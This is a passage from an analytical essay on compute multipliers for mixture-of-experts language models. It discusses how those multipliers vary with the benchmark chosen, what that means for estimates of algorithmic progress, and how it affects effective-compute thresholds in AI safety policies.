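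The Marin project, an open effort to build language models, ran a similar comparison. *MoE vs Dense 1b*, its log of the experiment, describes a 2-trillion-token dataset and two models, one modeled on OLMoE and the other on the dense OLMo-1B. At the same number of tokens, the MoE model was significantly better, and it also led on three standard benchmarks. The log's text gives no scores, so it supports a multiplier above one but not a specific value.

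Marin's dense model trained much faster per token than its MoE model, whose small experts used the chips inefficiently. The MoE model overtook the dense one only after about 20 hours, so a multiplier based on training hours would have been below one until then. In the OLMoE comparison, each chip also processed fewer tokens per second for the MoE model (23,600) than for the dense model (37,500), so a threefold saving in FLOPs became about a twofold saving in time.

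### Multipliers from released model families

The Qwen3 models allow a broader calculation. All of them trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the ratio of training compute between two of them is roughly the ratio of their active parameters. The base-model scores in the previous section then serve as a dense reference curve with points at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Applying the interpolation formula to the smaller MoE model, with 3 billion active parameters, gives these results:

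| Benchmark | Dense size with the same score (billions) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| MATH | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 29.2 | 9.7 |
| CRUX-O (code prediction) | 12.4 | 4.1 |

The two tests that depend most on knowledge have values of 5 to 6, and four of the five mathematics and code tests have lower values, between 2 and 4.3, as expected. The fifth, MultiPL-E, has the highest value of all. The 235-billion-parameter MoE model scores slightly lower on MultiPL-E than the 30-billion one despite using seven times as much compute, which is some reason to distrust the benchmark, but it would be wrong to drop only the result that doesn't fit.

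The MATH figure is sensitive for a different reason. The dense models' scores are nearly flat, as noted in the previous section, so a small change in the MoE model's score can change the multiplier a lot. Moving that score of 59.0 by two points either way gives multipliers from 1.8 to 2.9, and raising it by three gives 4.7. A score of 61.8 would correspond to two dense sizes, about 13 and 21 billion parameters, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

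The larger Qwen3 MoE model scores higher than the biggest dense model on six of the seven tests, so the dense curve gives only a lower bound for its multiplier on those tests. That bound is about 1.5, the ratio of the dense model's 32 billion parameters to the MoE model's 22 billion active parameters. On the seventh test, MultiPL-E, the multiplier is 1.2.

These multipliers compare whole designs, so they include the effect of the MoE models' extra layers. As in Ant Group's large comparison, the dense models were also trained on far more text than would make the best use of their compute, so the multipliers would probably be lower against the best dense models.

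Google's Switch models give an older set of multipliers, based on fine-tuned scores. Switch-Base beats T5-Large on pretraining loss and TriviaQA, even though T5-Large takes 3.4 times the compute, so both multipliers are above 3.4. Interpolation gives 2.0 on SuperGLUE, 1.9 on WinoGrande and 1.6 on ARC-Easy. Experts clearly helped less on the language-understanding tests than the loss suggests. The multipliers on the other two recall tests, 2.0 and 2.4, don't stand out from these. Each interpolated value assumes a straight line between two dense models, and fine-tuning adds uncertainty.

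### When the yardsticks point in opposite directions

Every multiplier so far has been above one, and only its size has depended on the yardstick. But in the Tokyo experiments, loss kept falling as the number of experts grew, while GSM8K performance in some series peaked and then declined.

Using the invented dense curves again, suppose that a model with 16 experts has a loss of 2.25 and solves 15% of the mathematics problems. Its compute multipliers are 4 for loss and 2 for mathematics. A version with 128 experts uses the same compute, reaches a loss of 2.19 and solves 12.9% of the problems, so its multipliers are 8 and 1.5. The extra experts therefore double the model's effective compute when it is measured by loss, but reduce it by a quarter when it is measured by mathematics.

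As long as dense scores rise with compute, the model with the higher score has the higher effective compute, so the direction of each change doesn't depend on the exact shape of the dense curve. Nakamura and colleagues mainly compared MoE models with one another, so their results show that the two multipliers can move in opposite directions, but not how large either one is. Both could still be well above one, in which case the sparser model would be a worse choice for mathematics than the less sparse one but better than a dense model.

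Dense models show conflicts of this kind too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small dense models using recipes published in different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on an average of ten benchmarks, but better on held-out educational web text. They suspect noise in the benchmark average. When scores are this noisy, whether a modest change looks like an improvement can depend on the measure.

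### When the choice matters

Forecasts mostly use the growth in effective compute from one model to the next, and the yardstick matters less for growth than for the level. If models 1 and 2 took C₁ and C₂ FLOPs, then

growth in effective compute = (C₂ / C₁) × (M_Y of model 2 / M_Y of model 1).

If both models have the same design, the second ratio is close to one on any yardstick. If a developer trains an MoE model and then another of the same sparsity with ten times the compute, effective compute grows about tenfold on loss, trivia and mathematics, because the multipliers of 4, 8 and 1.5 cancel out.

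The multipliers don't cancel if the earlier model was dense. With the same values, a tenfold increase in compute combined with a switch to experts raises effective compute 40-fold on loss, 80-fold on trivia and 15-fold on mathematics. A forecaster who used the 40-fold figure for mathematics would overestimate the gain by a factor of almost three.

Most current developers have already switched from dense to mixture-of-experts models, so the largest errors are in comparisons with older dense models. Smaller errors will remain as long as models keep getting sparser. Reducing the share of active parameters from 9% to 5% is a smaller change than reducing it from 100% to 9%, but if models are already near the turning point for mathematics, it could still improve some abilities and worsen others.

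The cancellation also assumes that a design's multiplier stays the same as compute grows. Under Ant Group's law, the loss-matched multiplier for one design rises from about 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to about 7.2 at 10²² FLOPs. No comparable law exists for trivia or mathematics.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers studying AI progress first used effective compute in image recognition, where one test dominated and the choice of yardstick seemed obvious. A well-known early estimate was that the compute needed to match AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, halved every 16 months until 2020. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many networks and estimated that effective compute doubled faster, about every nine months (95% confidence interval: 3.6 to 25 months). Both estimates are task-matched, with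 image recognition as the task.

For language models, Ho and colleagues instead compared models that predict text equally well. Their central estimate is that effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the difference between a multiplier of 1.5 and one of 8 is 2.4 doublings, or about 20 months of progress. An analyst who used a model's trivia multiplier to estimate how many months of progress it had made in mathematics would be wrong by that much.

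In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it choose among several solutions. Because these techniques help with different tasks, the team converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than twentyfold. These gains share a unit, but a fivefold gain on web browsing still doesn't help someone who needs proofs. MoE models raise the same problem because the gain from this single technique also depends on what is measured.

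Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to the innovations they could account for. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, the figure quoted in *We run out of data in 2028-2031*.) The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. That last figure includes their factor of two for experts, which, taken at face value, is about 9% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

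The factor of two is a cautious estimate from mixed evidence. One of its sources concerns image recognition, and another compares language models at equal compute and finds a gain substantially below two. Gundlach and colleagues mention OLMoE's larger gain but note that it lacks a controlled comparison of this kind, presumably because Muennighoff and colleagues didn't search for the best dense model at the same budget. The estimate therefore combines results that use different yardsticks and different baselines.

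This hardly matters for a total over eleven years. Replacing the factor of two with 1.5 would lower the average rate of progress from 2.09-fold a year to 2.04-fold, while using 8 would raise it to 2.37-fold. The uncertainty about LSTMs is far larger. A 25% change in the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents, with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

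Over a short period, the choice of yardstick matters a great deal. If a developer switched from dense to MoE models within two years and changed nothing else, the implied growth in effective compute would be 1.2-fold a year on a yardstick with a multiplier of 1.5, and 2.8-fold a year on one with a multiplier of 8.

The choice of reference model has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of MoE transformers trained with steadily more compute. The series' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over dense transformers stays constant because they assume that experts are always worth a factor of two. If the Ant Group's law holds for the design mentioned above, and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year (the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models), the gain over dense transformers would instead grow by about 15% a year on loss. Forethought's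 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that many past improvements in pretraining loss also grew with compute, and treats this as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward.

It also isn't safe to multiply the MoE factor by the factors for other improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they got 21.7, but the improvements together gave 7.9. They didn't test MoE, so its factor may or may not shrink in the same way when combined with other improvements.

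Estimates for recent models often use benchmarks rather than loss, partly because losses are comparable only between models with the same training text and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and developers use different ones. Patel and Han chose a benchmark average for this reason. They found that better data was worth a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. Their recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and experts aren't among the changes they list, so the 3.7 doesn't measure the gain from MoE.

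Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, gives an example that does compare a dense model with an MoE model. The sparse gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than the dense GPT-3, which used about the same training compute, and the review derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison. That rate includes both whatever experts contribute to MMLU scores and five years of better data and methods. The same two models would give a different rate on competition mathematics, and much of the difference would come from reinforcement learning.

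The review's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and the published estimates it collects range from 1.1 to 300. With uncertainty this wide, the choice of yardstick for experts is a secondary problem when estimating a general rate, but one of the main problems when forecasting a particular ability over the next year or two.

### Thresholds in safety policies

AI companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for testing after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the interval at twofold, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these intervals may no longer apply.

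A rule like this needs a multiplier whenever the design changes. Suppose the last model tested was dense and the next is an MoE model trained with three quarters of the compute. With the invented multipliers, effective compute has tripled on loss, grown sixfold on trivia and barely changed on mathematics. A fourfold rule based on loss would not require a new test, even though the model's recall had improved by more than the rule was meant to allow between tests. This would matter most for dangers that depend on specialist facts, as some biological ones may. For a danger that depends mainly on long chains of reasoning, the same rule would require tests sooner than necessary, which is safe but costs money.

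A poor multiplier does limited damage. It could delay a test, because effective compute determined when to test, but it couldn't change the result, because the tests measured the dangerous abilities directly. The Anthropic and DeepMind policies also called for testing every few months to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

The numbers behind such rules have been informal. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's policy included what it called an informal estimate of threefold progress a year in post-training, with no reasoning to support it.

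### One index or a multiplier for each ability?

The case for a single index is mainly practical. An economic model such as *GATE* needs one quantity to project forward, and so does a rule that triggers a test. Loss is smooth, takes little compute to measure, and responds to small improvements long before a small model can solve hard problems. Separate multipliers for ten benchmarks would be noisier, as the Qwen3 figures for MATH and MultiPL-E show, and a company could advertise whichever was highest. For models of one design, the separate multipliers would also mostly repeat the information in the index.

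If benchmarks are averaged, the multiplier still depends on which ones are included. In the invented example, an average of one trivia test and one mathematics test gives a multiplier of 3.7, close to the 4 from loss. With three trivia tests for each mathematics test it rises to 5.6, and with the proportions reversed it falls to 2.4. Many standard collections lean towards multiple-choice questions about facts and everyday situations, so averaging their scores would probably give experts a high multiplier.

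One argument for separate multipliers is that a forecast is usually about something specific. A projection of automated research depends far more on mathematics and code than on trivia, so basing it on an index that rises while mathematics gets worse would be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues make the related argument that a single figure for FLOP efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress, which also includes stability, capability and the cost of running a model.

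The second position is stronger when the architecture changes, and the first is good enough otherwise. A developer that keeps one design can track its training runs by loss without missing much. If it moved to a new design, or a much sparser one, it would need to train a few small dense models on the same data and publish the curves for loss, recall, mathematics and code, with error ranges. Where the dense curve is flat, the multiplier's error range would be so wide that the score itself would be more useful. Where no dense model matches the mixture-of-experts model's score, the multiplier could only be reported as a lower bound, like the 1.5 for the larger Qwen3 model.
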